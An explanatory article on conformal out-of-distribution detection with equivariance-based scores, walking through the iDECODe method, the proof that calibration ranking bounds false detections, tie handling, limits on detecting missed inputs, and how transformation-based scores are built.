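# Conformal out-of-distribution detection using learned equivariance: building a detector with a bounded false-detection rate

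## The problem of unfamiliar inputs and the idea behind the detector

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained machine-learning model comes from the same source as its training data. It is needed because a neural network returns an answer for any input in the right format. For example, an image classifier with ten classes can only answer with one of those ten, even when the image belongs to none of them.

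The CIFAR-10 dataset holds 60,000 small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, while SVHN holds images of house numbers from Google Street View. A network trained to classify CIFAR-10 has no correct label for any image in SVHN. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained such a network in the ordinary way and tested it on both datasets. Its confidence averaged 94.9% on new CIFAR-10 photographs, of which it mislabelled 8.87%, and 80.0% on the house numbers, all of which it mislabelled.

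Confidence here means softmax confidence. The last layer of a classifier computes one raw number per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}.$$

The largest $p_k$ is the softmax confidence. The exponential grows so fast that a modest lead for one raw number becomes near-certainty, so the confidence may not reflect the probability of being right. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Hein and colleagues also proved that in ReLU networks, a very common type whose units replace negative values with zero, the confidence approaches 100% when almost any input is multiplied by a large enough constant. Pixel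 values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to photographs, and the 80% on house numbers is a measurement, not a consequence of the theorem.

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Whether an input is OOD therefore depends on the training set. For example, CIFAR-100 contains photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10, but they are OOD for a network trained on CIFAR-10 because the two datasets have no classes in common. A network can also misclassify an in-distribution input, for example by labeling a dog as a cat, but an OOD detector is not meant to catch such errors. When the detector flags an input, the system can abstain, meaning it withholds the network's prediction and relies on something else, such as a second sensor in a car or a doctor's own reading of a scan.

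Most detectors have two parts: a score that should be higher for OOD inputs, and a threshold above which the system flags an input. The simplest score, proposed by Hendrycks and Gimpel, is softmax confidence with its sign reversed. It works better than the 80% figure might suggest, because detection depends on whether unfamiliar inputs get lower confidence than familiar ones, and they usually do. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which credits the pair with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection", still described their score as a baseline that is not trivial to beat.

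Choosing the threshold is a separate difficulty. A rule such as "flag anything below 90% confidence" does not show how many ordinary inputs it will reject. According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), the link between a score threshold and the rate of false alarms is typically unclear until the system is running, and by then its operators may have learned to ignore it because of too many false alarms. *iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) introduced a detector that changes both the score and the threshold. It computes the score from a network's response to transformations of the input and sets the threshold by ranking against held-out data.

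### Equivariance as a test of familiarity

Let $f$ be a network, $x$ an input and $g$ a transformation of the input, such as a rotation by 90 degrees. The network is equivariant with respect to a set of transformations if each $g$ in the set has a matching, known change $g'$ of the output such that, for every $x$,

$$f(g(x)) = g'(f(x)).$$

With an equivariant network, transforming the input and then running the network gives the same result as running the network and then applying $g'$ to its output. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, give the example of an object detector that draws boxes around things in a picture. If the picture is rotated, the boxes should rotate with it. Invariance is the special case in which $g'$ does nothing. For example, a classifier that separates cats from dogs should return the same label for a photograph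 and its mirror image. The equivariance error is the gap between the network's actual output on the transformed input and the output that equivariance predicts.

A network can be equivariant by construction or by training. Convolutional networks reuse the same weights at every position in an image, which makes their features equivariant to shifts, and group-convolutional networks do the same for other transformations such as rotations. This equivariance holds for all inputs, familiar or not. Training with data augmentation is more common. The training set includes rotated copies of each image under the original label, and the network gets better at treating them alike. But augmentation doesn't force the network to treat rotated copies of other images alike.

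Kaur and colleagues conjectured from this that equivariance learned from data holds on inputs like the training data and tends to fail on others. The detector therefore treats a large equivariance error as a sign that an input is OOD. This requires the weaker, learned kind of equivariance. If the architecture guaranteed exact equivariance, the error would be zero for both cats and house numbers and could not be used to tell them apart.

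Independent evidence supports the conjecture, and some of it predates the method. In *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) trained simple networks on either handwritten digits or small pictures of clothing, with every image also appearing at rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees. They then measured how much a network's output varied across the four orientations of a test image. The variation was low on the kind of image the network had trained on. When they showed clothing to the digit network, the variation rose over the course of training while it fell on digits, which is the pattern the detector needs. They also proved that the effect does not extend to linear models with a strictly convex loss, because training these on rotated copies yields a function that is exactly invariant for every input. The conjecture is therefore about non-linear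 networks, which have no such guarantee.

Other results are less favorable to the detector. Kvinge and colleagues compared three image networks on a range of unfamiliar datasets: one trained on randomly rotated digits, one with rotation equivariance built into its architecture, and one with random weights and no training. In the internal features, the network trained on rotated digits was far more invariant than the untrained one and not very far behind the one with built-in equivariance. Some of what it had learned about rotation did carry over to new data, which is a problem for a detector that relies on this not happening. At the softmax output, however, the untrained network was the most invariant of the three, probably because its output hardly changes with the input, whether rotated or not. A very strange image could produce a low equivariance error in the same way. Kaur and colleagues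 met a version of this problem when they tried a standard measure of distance between probability distributions as their error. Detection was relatively poor, because the distance is small if the network spreads its probability evenly over all classes both before and after the rotation.

Even on familiar data, the measured invariance error depends on where in the network it is measured. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) found that networks trained with augmentation had a high invariance error in their raw class scores, although the error in their final probabilities was moderately low and their accuracy under transformation was high. So the conjecture is best treated as a tendency whose strength depends on the network, the transformations and the kind of unfamiliar data. The guarantee on the false-detection rate does not depend on the conjecture.

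### Ranking against held-out data

The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. It usually produces a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) stress that this holds even if the underlying model is very poor, though the sets then become large.

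Detection needs only a few ingredients of the theory. A non-conformity score is a number that is larger the less an input resembles the training data; the equivariance error is one choice among many. The calibration set is a collection of in-distribution inputs that played no part in training. To test a new input, one computes its score and ranks it among the scores of the calibration set. With $k$ calibration inputs, of which $c$ score at least as high as the new one, the conformal p-value is

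$$p = \frac{c+1}{k+1}.$$

Suppose the calibration set has 999 images and 20 of them score at least as high as the new input. Then $p = 21/1000 = 0.021$. The system flags an input when $p$ is below a threshold ε that the user picks in advance, so it flags this input at ε = 0.05 but not at ε = 0.02.

The false-detection rate is the probability that the system flags an in-distribution input, and ε is an upper bound on it. The argument for the bound uses only the ranks of the scores. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. This requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration inputs and the new input would leave their joint distribution unchanged, as is the case for independent draws from one distribution. The bound is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over possible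 calibration sets but not necessarily for each one.

The bound on the false-detection rate does not depend on the quality of the score. A detector that assigned every input a random number would also satisfy it, and at ε = 0.05 would flag about 5% of house numbers and about 5% of cats. The detection rate, the share of OOD inputs that the system flags, has no guarantee. It depends on the score, and so on how well the conjecture about learned equivariance holds for the unfamiliar data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) describes a similar division of labour, in which research on OOD detection supplies the scores and conformal prediction provides a way to interpret them.

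Conformal ranking has been used to find anomalies for about as long as the theory has existed, and Novello and colleagues trace this use to work by Vovk and others in 2003. Laxhammar and Falkman named it conformal anomaly detection in 2011, in work on unusual trajectories. Their first version recomputed the score of every training point each time a new input arrived, which is impractical if each score takes a lot of computation. Their inductive version of 2015 split the data once, into a proper training set and a calibration set, so that the calibration scores could stay fixed. iDECODe, which Kaur and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2022, keeps the 2015 framework and uses the equivariance error as the score. It combines the errors from several random transformations, since an unfamiliar input may have a low error on a single one by chance.

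### How to read the reported figures

Kaur and colleagues use "FDR" for the false-detection rate, but in statistics it normally means the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are in-distribution. The two rates can differ widely. If a detector with a false-detection rate of 5% sees 990 in-distribution inputs and 10 OOD ones, it will flag about 50 of the in-distribution inputs, so even if it catches all ten OOD inputs, roughly 83% of its flags will be false.

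A detection rate means little without the false-detection rate at which it was measured, because a detector that flags every input catches every OOD input. Kaur and colleagues report "TNR at 90% TPR", the true negative rate at a true positive rate of 90%. They count in-distribution inputs as positives, so a true positive is an ordinary input that passes, a true negative is an OOD input that gets flagged, and their figure is the detection rate at a 10% false-detection rate. For softmax confidence on house numbers they give 55.71%, which means that a threshold that wrongly flags one CIFAR-10 photograph in ten catches a little over half of the house numbers. The 10% is the rate on the test data, not the bound ε. Novello and colleagues instead count OOD inputs as positives, so their "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" is the false-detection rate of a detector that catches 95% of OOD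 inputs. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking which inputs each paper treats as positive.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the problem. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Swapping the positives and negatives and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged. Hein and colleagues measured an AUROC of 85.0% for softmax confidence, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data. The digit classifier with 91% confidence in random noise still reached 90%, because its confidence in real digits was even higher. But AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use, and it doesn't test the bound on the false-detection rate. A conformal detector replaces scores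 with their ranks, which barely changes how inputs are ordered by unusualness, so its AUROC is almost the same as that of the underlying score.

### The procedure

1. Train a network on in-distribution data so that it learns a known response to a chosen set of transformations, for example the same label for every rotation of an image, or a correct guess at which rotation someone applied.
2. Hold out a calibration set of in-distribution inputs that the network never sees in training. For CIFAR-10, Kaur and colleagues kept back 5,000 of the 50,000 training images.
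3. Score each calibration input: draw several transformations at random, measure the equivariance error for each, and add the errors up. Score each new input in the same way, with fresh random draws.
4. Rank the new score among the calibration scores and compute the p-value $(c+1)/(k+1)$.
5. Flag the input as OOD, and abstain, if the p-value is below ε. Otherwise use the network's prediction.

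## How ranking against calibration data bounds false detections

Laxhammar and Falkman's inductive framework works with any non-conformity score, not just the equivariance error, so the argument for the bound doesn't depend on which score is used. The score could be the distance from an input to its nearest neighbours in the training data, or the negative of the softmax confidence.

### Splitting the data

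Suppose a developer has $l$ in-distribution examples. The framework splits them into a proper training set of $m$ examples and a calibration set of the remaining $k = l - m$. Everything the score depends on, such as the weights of a network or a store of reference images, comes from the proper training set. The result is a fixed function $s$ that turns an input into a number. Applied to the calibration inputs it gives $s_1, \dots, s_k$, and applied to a new input it gives $s_{\text{new}}$. In this notation the conformal p-value is

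$$p = \frac{\#\{j : s_j \ge s_{\text{new}}\} + 1}{k+1},$$

where $\#$ means "the number of". The added 1 counts the new score itself, so $p$ is the share of all $k+1$ scores that are at least as large as the new one.

The developer has to fix $s$ before looking at the calibration set, because the ranking is fair only if $s$ was built without the calibration inputs, just as it was built without the input under test. Suppose $s$ is the distance to the nearest reference image, and the developer mistakenly stores the calibration images among the reference images. Each calibration image is then its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, and any new photograph, however ordinary, has a larger distance. With 99 calibration images, the new photograph's p-value is 1/100, so at ε = 0.05 the detector flags every new photograph.

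A network trained on its calibration images causes a milder version of the same problem. It fits those images better than new ones, so their scores come out too low, and the false-detection rate can exceed ε without any visible sign. The same can happen if a developer tries twenty scoring functions and keeps the one that looks best on the calibration set, because the calibration scores are then no longer comparable to new ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore require researchers to choose the test statistic before observing the data. The developer can instead compare scoring functions on the proper training set or on a third portion of the data.

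The bound holds even if the proper training set is small or badly labelled, because it requires only that the calibration inputs and the new input be exchangeable once $s$ is fixed.

Laxhammar and Falkman's earlier version, full conformal detection, needs no split. It adds the new input to the $l$ examples and scores each of the $l+1$ points relative to the enlarged set. The ranking is still fair, in this case because the new input helps build the score in the same way as every other point. Every example can therefore be used for both training and ranking. But if the score comes from a trained network, following the definition literally means retraining the network for each new input. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that would be 10,000 training runs, each followed by about 50,000 scores. The split version trains once and computes one score per test image, but its network is not trained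 on the 5,000 calibration images.

### Why the bound holds

Suppose the new input is in-distribution, and that it and the calibration inputs are exchangeable. The same function $s$ produces every score, so reordering the inputs reorders the scores in the same way, and the $k+1$ scores are exchangeable as well. (If the score involves random transformations, the detector must also draw these in the same way for every input.)

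Assume for now that no two scores are equal. There are $(k+1)!$ ways to order $k+1$ different scores from largest to smallest, and exchangeability makes all of them equally likely. The new score is in $j$-th place in $k!$ of these orders, since the other $k$ scores can fill the remaining places in any way. The probability that it is the $j$-th largest is therefore

$$\frac{k!}{(k+1)!} = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

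whichever place $j$ one asks about. If the new score is the $j$-th largest, then $j-1$ calibration scores exceed it and $p = j/(k+1)$. So $p$ takes each of the values $1/(k+1), 2/(k+1), \dots, 1$ with the same probability.

The detector flags the input when $p < \varepsilon$, which means $j < \varepsilon(k+1)$. The number of positive whole numbers strictly below $\varepsilon(k+1)$ is $\lceil \varepsilon(k+1) \rceil - 1$, where $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ means rounding up. Each has probability $1/(k+1)$, so

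$$P(p < \varepsilon) = \frac{\lceil \varepsilon(k+1) \rceil - 1}{k+1} < \varepsilon.$$

This proof uses no large-sample approximation and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution of the images or scores. It also doesn't require independence. Angelopoulos and colleagues give drawing without replacement from a finite collection as an example of data that are exchangeable but not independent. A hospital draws this way when it randomly divides an archive of scans into calibration and test sets. A scan that lands in one set cannot land in the other, but every order of drawing is equally likely.

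The bound is only marginal because the probability in the proof covers the draw of both the calibration set and the new input.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) explains that the calibration set is used to estimate a probability. If the exact distribution of in-distribution scores were known, the probability that an ordinary input scores at least as high as the new one would be a perfect p-value. In practice the distribution is unknown, so this probability is estimated by the fraction of calibration scores that are at least as high as the new input's score. The 1 added to the numerator and denominator corrects for using only $k$ scores.

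The bound fails without the correction. With 99 calibration inputs, an ordinary new input has a 1% chance of scoring higher than all of them. When that happens, the uncorrected fraction is 0/99, which is below any ε, so a detector set to a false-detection rate of at most 0.1% would actually flag 1% of ordinary inputs.

### A worked example, and how small a p-value can get

With $k = 99$ calibration scores and ε = 0.05, suppose a new photograph scores 7.1 and only two calibration scores, 7.4 and 9.0, are at least as large. Then $p = (2+1)/100 = 0.03$, which is below 0.05, so the detector flags the photograph. If four calibration scores were at least as large, the p-value would be exactly 0.05 and the detector would not flag it.

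With these settings, the detector flags an input exactly when its score exceeds the fourth-largest calibration score, so it can store that score as a threshold instead of computing a p-value for each input. It flags an in-distribution input when the p-value is 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 or 0.04. Each of these values has a probability of 1%, so the actual false-detection rate is 4%.

The rate is one percentage point under 5% because the detector requires $p$ to be strictly less than ε. Statisticians usually reject a hypothesis when $p$ is at most ε, which here would give exactly 5%. Kaur and colleagues mention this convention but follow Laxhammar and Falkman in using the strict rule. Their proof of the bound gives the false-detection rate as $\lfloor (k+1)\varepsilon \rfloor/(k+1)$, where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ means rounding down, but this is the rate for the "at most" rule. When $(k+1)\varepsilon$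 is a whole number, the strict rule in their algorithm gives a rate lower by $1/(k+1)$. Neither rate exceeds ε, so the bound still holds.

With a small calibration set, the choice of rule can decide whether the detector works at all:

| Calibration inputs $k$ | Smallest possible p-value | False-detection rate if flagging at $p < 0.05$ | False-detection rate if flagging at $p \le 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
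| 19 | 0.05 | 0% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.0476 | 4.76% | 4.76% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 4% | 5% |
| 999 | 0.001 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.0002 | 4.999% | 4.999% |

With 19 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, which is not below 0.05, so the detector never flags anything. With 20, it can. The strict rule can flag an input only if $k + 1 > 1/\varepsilon$, which requires at least 100 calibration inputs for ε = 0.01 and at least 1,000 for ε = 0.001. With the 5,000 images that Kaur and colleagues held out, the two rules give the same results at ε = 0.05.

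Because the p-value cannot fall below $1/(k+1)$, an image whose score is a thousand times the largest calibration score gets the same p-value as one whose score is barely above it. This doesn't matter for a yes-or-no decision, but the p-value is a poor measure of how strange an input is once its score exceeds every calibration score. The raw scores are better for sorting flagged inputs by strangeness.

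### Ties

The proof assumed that no two scores are equal. Kaur and colleagues also assume this, and state that it holds if the data have a probability density and the total score strictly increases with each error included in it. Digital images take a finite number of values, so strictly speaking they have no density, and some scores tie by design.

The bound still holds when scores are tied. If ties were broken at random, the new score would again be equally likely to take any rank, and the proof would apply to the p-value computed from that rank. The actual formula counts every tied calibration score as "at least as large", so its p-value is never smaller than the one from random tie-breaking, and the detector flags no more often. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the bound with ties allowed, assuming only exchangeability.

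Tied scores can make the detector too conservative. Suppose the score is the number of rotations, out of 90, 180 and 270 degrees, that change a classifier's label. Of 99 calibration images, 80 score zero, 12 score one, 5 score two and 2 score three. A new image that scores three has $p = (2+1)/100 = 0.03$, so the detector flags it at ε = 0.05. An image that scores two has $p = (7+1)/100 = 0.08$ and is not flagged. The detector therefore flags only images whose label changes under all three rotations, and part of the permitted 5% goes unused. If every input has the same score, $p$ is always 1 and the detector never flags anything.

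Smoothed p-values, which go back to Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, recover the unused part by drawing a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 for each new input:

$$p = \frac{\#\{j : s_j > s_{\text{new}}\} + U\,(\#\{j : s_j = s_{\text{new}}\} + 1)}{k+1}.$$

For an in-distribution input, the smoothed p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, so the false-detection rate is exactly ε. In the rotation example, an image that scores two now has a p-value of $(2 + 6U)/100$, which is between 0.02 and 0.08, and the detector flags it half the time. Smoothing also lets the detector with 19 calibration inputs flag inputs. The new score exceeds all the others for 5% of in-distribution inputs, and the p-value is then $U/20$, which is below 0.05.

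The drawback of smoothing is that the same image can pass one time and be flagged the next, which would be hard to explain to a doctor who submits a scan twice. Smoothing makes little difference when scores rarely tie and the calibration set is large, and Kaur and colleagues report essentially the same results with and without it.

### Why there is no bound on missed detections

The proof doesn't depend on what the score measures, so even a random number satisfies the bound while detecting nothing. Low likelihood under a deep generative model seems a natural non-conformity score, yet it can do worse than a random number. A deep generative model is a network that learns the probability distribution of its training images, and some of these models can compute a likelihood for any image. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and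 Ranganath, 2021) recounts that models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihoods to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, so detection is worse than chance. Conformal ranking would still keep this detector's false-detection rate within ε, but most of the house numbers would rank as more ordinary than the photographs.

The calibration set is a sample of in-distribution scores, so the developer can use it to estimate how often the detector will falsely flag in-distribution inputs. The developer can't use it to estimate how often the detector will miss OOD inputs, because that depends on how OOD inputs score and the set contains none of those scores.

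Zhang and colleagues proved that no score does well on all OOD data. For any score, they construct OOD distributions on which the detection rate equals the false-detection rate at every threshold, so the detector does no better than guessing. This is possible because a score reduces an image to a single number, and many different images share the same number. Suppose ten photographs have the same score and are equally common in the in-distribution data. A second source produces only one of the ten, but ten times as often, and otherwise matches the in-distribution data. The two distributions differ, but their scores have exactly the same distribution, so a detector that uses one score at a time cannot tell them apart, even with perfect knowledge of the in-distribution data.

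The source in this example is contrived, since it shows only ordinary photographs at unusual frequencies, and few people would want an alarm for that. But the result also applies to unfamiliar images whose scores have the same distribution as those of ordinary ones. For a score based on equivariance, these could come from any source on which the network is as stable under rotation as on its training data. The theorem rules out a useful guarantee for all OOD data at once, but a CIFAR-10 detector may still be able to detect house numbers. Zhang and colleagues argue that these two datasets have no images in common, and that likelihoods fail on them because the models estimate the distribution badly. They conclude that any analysis of a detector has to state which OOD distributions it is about.

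More training data does not remove the difficulty either. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 conference paper on when OOD detection is learnable. Learnable here means that some algorithm, seeing only in-distribution examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best detector in its class as the number of examples grows. The same rate of convergence must hold for every pair of in-distribution and OOD distributions under consideration.

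If all pairs of in-distribution and OOD distributions are allowed, OOD detection is not learnable for any class that contains at least two ways of dividing inputs into familiar and unfamiliar. This is because the two distributions can overlap. When an image could come from either one, the best decision depends on how common OOD inputs are, and in-distribution examples contain no information about that.

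Fang and colleagues show that even without overlap, learning can fail for classes of models with finite VC dimension. VC dimension measures a class's flexibility, and when it is finite, a classifier can normally be learned from labelled examples. They also show that for fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are $256^{3072}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so finiteness is little help in practice.

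They get positive results by narrowing the problem. If there are finitely many possible in-distribution sources, detection is learnable exactly when, for each source, one detector in the class can be nearly optimal both on that source's data and on every kind of OOD data under consideration. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere. Their definition of learnability is demanding because it requires a single rate across all the pairs, and a detector can still work well on particular data when the definition isn't met. These theorems don't rule out the conformal bound because it guarantees nothing about OOD inputs.

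### What it takes to bound missed detections

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, bound missed detections by assuming access to some of the OOD data. Their example classifier identifies insects in freshwater samples, where some specimens, called aliens, belong to species it has never seen. Besides a clean set of known species, the developer has an unlabelled set in which a fraction α of the specimens are aliens, and knows α or an upper bound on it. The method also assumes that future aliens come from the same distribution as those in the unlabelled set, although their share may change.

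An anomaly detector trained on the clean data scores both sets. Let $F_0(x)$, $F_a(x)$ and $F_m(x)$ be the fractions of known specimens, aliens and the mixture that score at most $x$. Since the mixture contains the other two in known proportions,

$$F_m(x) = (1-\alpha)F_0(x) + \alpha F_a(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad F_a(x) = \frac{F_m(x) - (1-\alpha)F_0(x)}{\alpha}.$$

The two sets give estimates of $F_m$ and $F_0$, and the formula uses them to estimate the distribution of alien scores without any labelled aliens. The algorithm then picks the highest threshold at which the estimated share of missed aliens is at most a target $q$, for example 5%.

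Because these are estimates, the guarantee includes a margin of error $t$. It states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the algorithm misses at most a fraction $q + t$ of the aliens, provided that the scores have continuous distributions and each set contains

$$n > \frac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\frac{1}{t^2}\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

specimens. This is a lot of data when aliens are rare. To catch at least 90% of aliens with 95% confidence, using $q = t = 0.05$, the formula asks for about 315,000 specimens in each set if one in ten is an alien, and about 35 million if one in a hundred is. In simulations with at most 10,000 points per set and a target of 95%, Liu and colleagues found that the share of aliens detected often fell short when the sets were small and aliens rare, as the theory predicts. With larger sets and more aliens, the algorithm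 generally met the target.

If the developer knows only an upper bound on α, the guarantee still holds, provided aliens do not tend to score lower than known specimens. Overestimating α lowers the threshold, which causes more false alarms. A poor anomaly detector also causes more false alarms. If its score were pure noise, the algorithm would have to flag about 95% of the known insects to catch 95% of the aliens. In conformal detection, a poor score causes missed detections instead.

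Kaur and colleagues object that this approach needs OOD data to train the detector, and that the result may not carry over to other kinds of OOD data. The first objection is slightly inaccurate, because the anomaly detector trains only on clean data and the mixture is used to set the threshold. The second is right, because the approach assumes that future aliens resemble past ones. That assumption suits a biologist who samples the same streams every year better than it suits a car that may meet anything on the road. In a later journal version, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (2022), Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues still wrote that no algorithm guarantees the detection of aliens under general assumptions. Without a sample of future OOD data, developers can only measure the detection rate on datasets they choose, and the result holds for inputs like those.

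## Building a score from a network's response to transformed inputs

The conformal bound holds for any score, so the score only decides how many OOD inputs the detector catches. To build one from equivariance, a developer has to choose a set of transformations, a way to train the network to respond to them predictably, and a loss that measures how far the network's response is from the expected one. For an input $x$ and a transformation $g$, Kaur and colleagues define the score as

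$$L[M(g(x)),\; g'M(x)].$$

Here $M$ is the network. The equivariance error is the gap between $M(g(x))$ and $g'M(x)$, and the loss $L$ turns this gap into a single number. iDECODe uses this formula in two forms.

### Comparing two predictions, or guessing the transformation

The first form suits an ordinary classifier trained with data augmentation. Its output should stay the same under $g$, so the score is the squared difference between the two predictions:

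$$\|M(g(x)) - M(x)\|_2^2.$$

Suppose a classifier's output for a photograph is 90% cat, 8% dog and 2% horse, and its output for a rotated copy is 85%, 12% and 3%. The score is the sum of the squared changes, $0.05^2 + 0.04^2 + 0.01^2 = 0.0042$. If rotating an image of a house number changes the output from 80%, 10% and 10% to 10%, 20% and 70%, the score is 0.86. The developer can compute this score with the classifier already in use if it was trained with the right augmentation.

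In the second form, the network's task is to work out which transformation someone applied. The correct answer is $g$ itself, whatever the image shows, so the score becomes

$$L[M(g(x)),\; g].$$

If there are only a few transformations, such as four rotations, the loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct transformation. A probability of 98% gives a score of 0.02, 25% gives 1.39, and 2% gives 3.91. If the transformation has continuous parameters, the loss is the squared distance between the true and predicted values. Neither loss needs class labels, so the score also works when all the training images belong to a single class.

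Guessing a transformation is an odd kind of equivariance, because the expected output doesn't depend on $x$. According to *Learning Generalized Transformation Equivariant Representations via Autoencoding Transformations* (2019), if a network's internal features are equivariant, it should be possible to recover the transformation from the features of the original and the transformed image. But a network that can recover the transformation may not have equivariant features, because it could also recognize a rotation from an accidental trace, such as blank corners. It would then do so equally well on any image.

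### Autoencoding Variational Transformations

For its image experiments, iDECODe takes its training method from Autoencoding Variational Transformations (*AVT*; Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). Qi and colleagues designed the method for learning useful image features without labels, not for detection. Training for invariance doesn't work without labels, because a network can achieve perfect invariance by returning the same output for every image. Training a network to recover the transformation prevents this.

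The method has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. For each training image $x$, the procedure draws a random transformation $t$. The encoder turns the transformed image into a mean $f_\theta$ and a spread $\sigma_\theta$ and then adds random noise $\epsilon$ to get a feature vector:

$$z = f_\theta(t(x)) + \sigma_\theta(t(x)) \circ \epsilon,$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. The same encoder, with the same weights, turns the original image into a vector $\tilde z$. The decoder receives both vectors and outputs a normal distribution over the parameters of $t$, with a mean $d_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each parameter $t_i$. Training adjusts both parts to make the true transformation as probable as possible. Up to a constant, the loss for one image is

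$$-\log q_\phi(t \mid z, \tilde z) = \sum_i \left[\frac{(t_i - d_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + \log \sigma_i\right].$$

A large $\sigma_i$ softens the penalty for a wrong guess, but the $\log \sigma_i$ term makes it costly to be vague about everything.

Qi and colleagues derive this loss from the mutual information $I(t; z \mid \tilde z)$, which measures how much $z$ reveals about the transformation to someone who already has $\tilde z$. Nobody can compute it directly for a deep network, but it has a lower bound:

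$$I(t; z \mid \tilde z) \ge H(t \mid \tilde z) + \mathbb{E}\,[\log q_\phi(t \mid z, \tilde z)].$$

The entropy $H(t \mid \tilde z)$ doesn't depend on the network's weights, so reducing the loss raises the bound. In the ideal case, the original image adds no information about $z$ beyond what $\tilde z$ and $t$ provide. The features of the original and the transformation then determine the features of the transformed image, so the network is equivariant in a general, non-linear sense.

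For CIFAR-10, Kaur and colleagues built this design into a ResNet34, a standard 34-layer image network. They placed the encoder before the network's last block, averaged the final features over all positions, joined the two resulting vectors and passed them to a two-layer decoder. Their loss is the squared error between the true and predicted transformation, which the formula above reduces to if every $\sigma_i$ has the same fixed value. The detector uses this training loss as its score.

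It is unclear how much the variational part matters. On CIFAR-10 classification, features from the variational method gave an error rate of 7.75%, compared with 7.82% for a deterministic predecessor. Kaur and colleagues don't compare the two as detectors.

This network receives both the original image and the transformed one, although the notation $M(g(x))$ shows only the transformed one. It could therefore find a rotation by comparing the two, without having learned what an upright dog looks like. A network that did this well for all images would be useless as a detector, so the method relies on the network learning something more specific to its training data.

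### The transformations

The first set that Kaur and colleagues use for images consists of projective transformations, which make a flat picture look as if someone had photographed it at an angle. They move the point $(u,v)$ to

$$\left(\frac{h_1u+h_2v+h_3}{h_7u+h_8v+1},\; \frac{h_4u+h_5v+h_6}{h_7u+h_8v+1}\right),$$

so eight numbers describe each transformation. To draw one at random, the procedure scales the image by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, rotates it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and moves each of the four corners horizontally and vertically by up to 0.125 of the image's width and height. For a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, this means up to 4 pixels. The score is the mean squared error over the parameters.

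The second set consists of rotations by a whole number of degrees in one of four ranges: −10 to 10, 80 to 100, 170 to 190, and 260 to 280. Each range contains 21 angles, so there are 84 possible rotations. The network only has to predict the range, and the score is the cross-entropy of that prediction. Kaur and colleagues chose these ranges to compare their detector fairly with an earlier one that used four rotations.

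Sound has no natural equivalent of rotation, so for recordings from the FSDNoisy18k dataset the transformations are the time and frequency masks of SpecAugment, a speech recognition technique that blanks out a stretch of time or a band of frequencies in a spectrogram. Kaur and colleagues trained a classifier on masked recordings and used the first form of the score, the squared difference between predictions. The second form would suit these masks poorly, because a blank band is easy to locate in any recording, familiar or not. With five masks per recording, the first form's mean AUROC was 59.31%, not far above chance.

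### Why KL divergence worked poorly

The squared difference is only one way to compare two predictions. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

This is the measure that gave Kaur and colleagues relatively poor detection, because it is also low when both predictions are close to uniform.

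Suppose a classifier with ten classes assigns a familiar photograph probabilities of 98% for cat and 2% for dog, and assigns the rotated copy 95% and 5%. The KL divergence between the two outputs is 0.012. For an unfamiliar image, the classifier gives one class 12% and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, and after rotation a different class gets the 12%. The top label has changed, but the divergence is only 0.005, so the unfamiliar image ranks as more normal than the cat.

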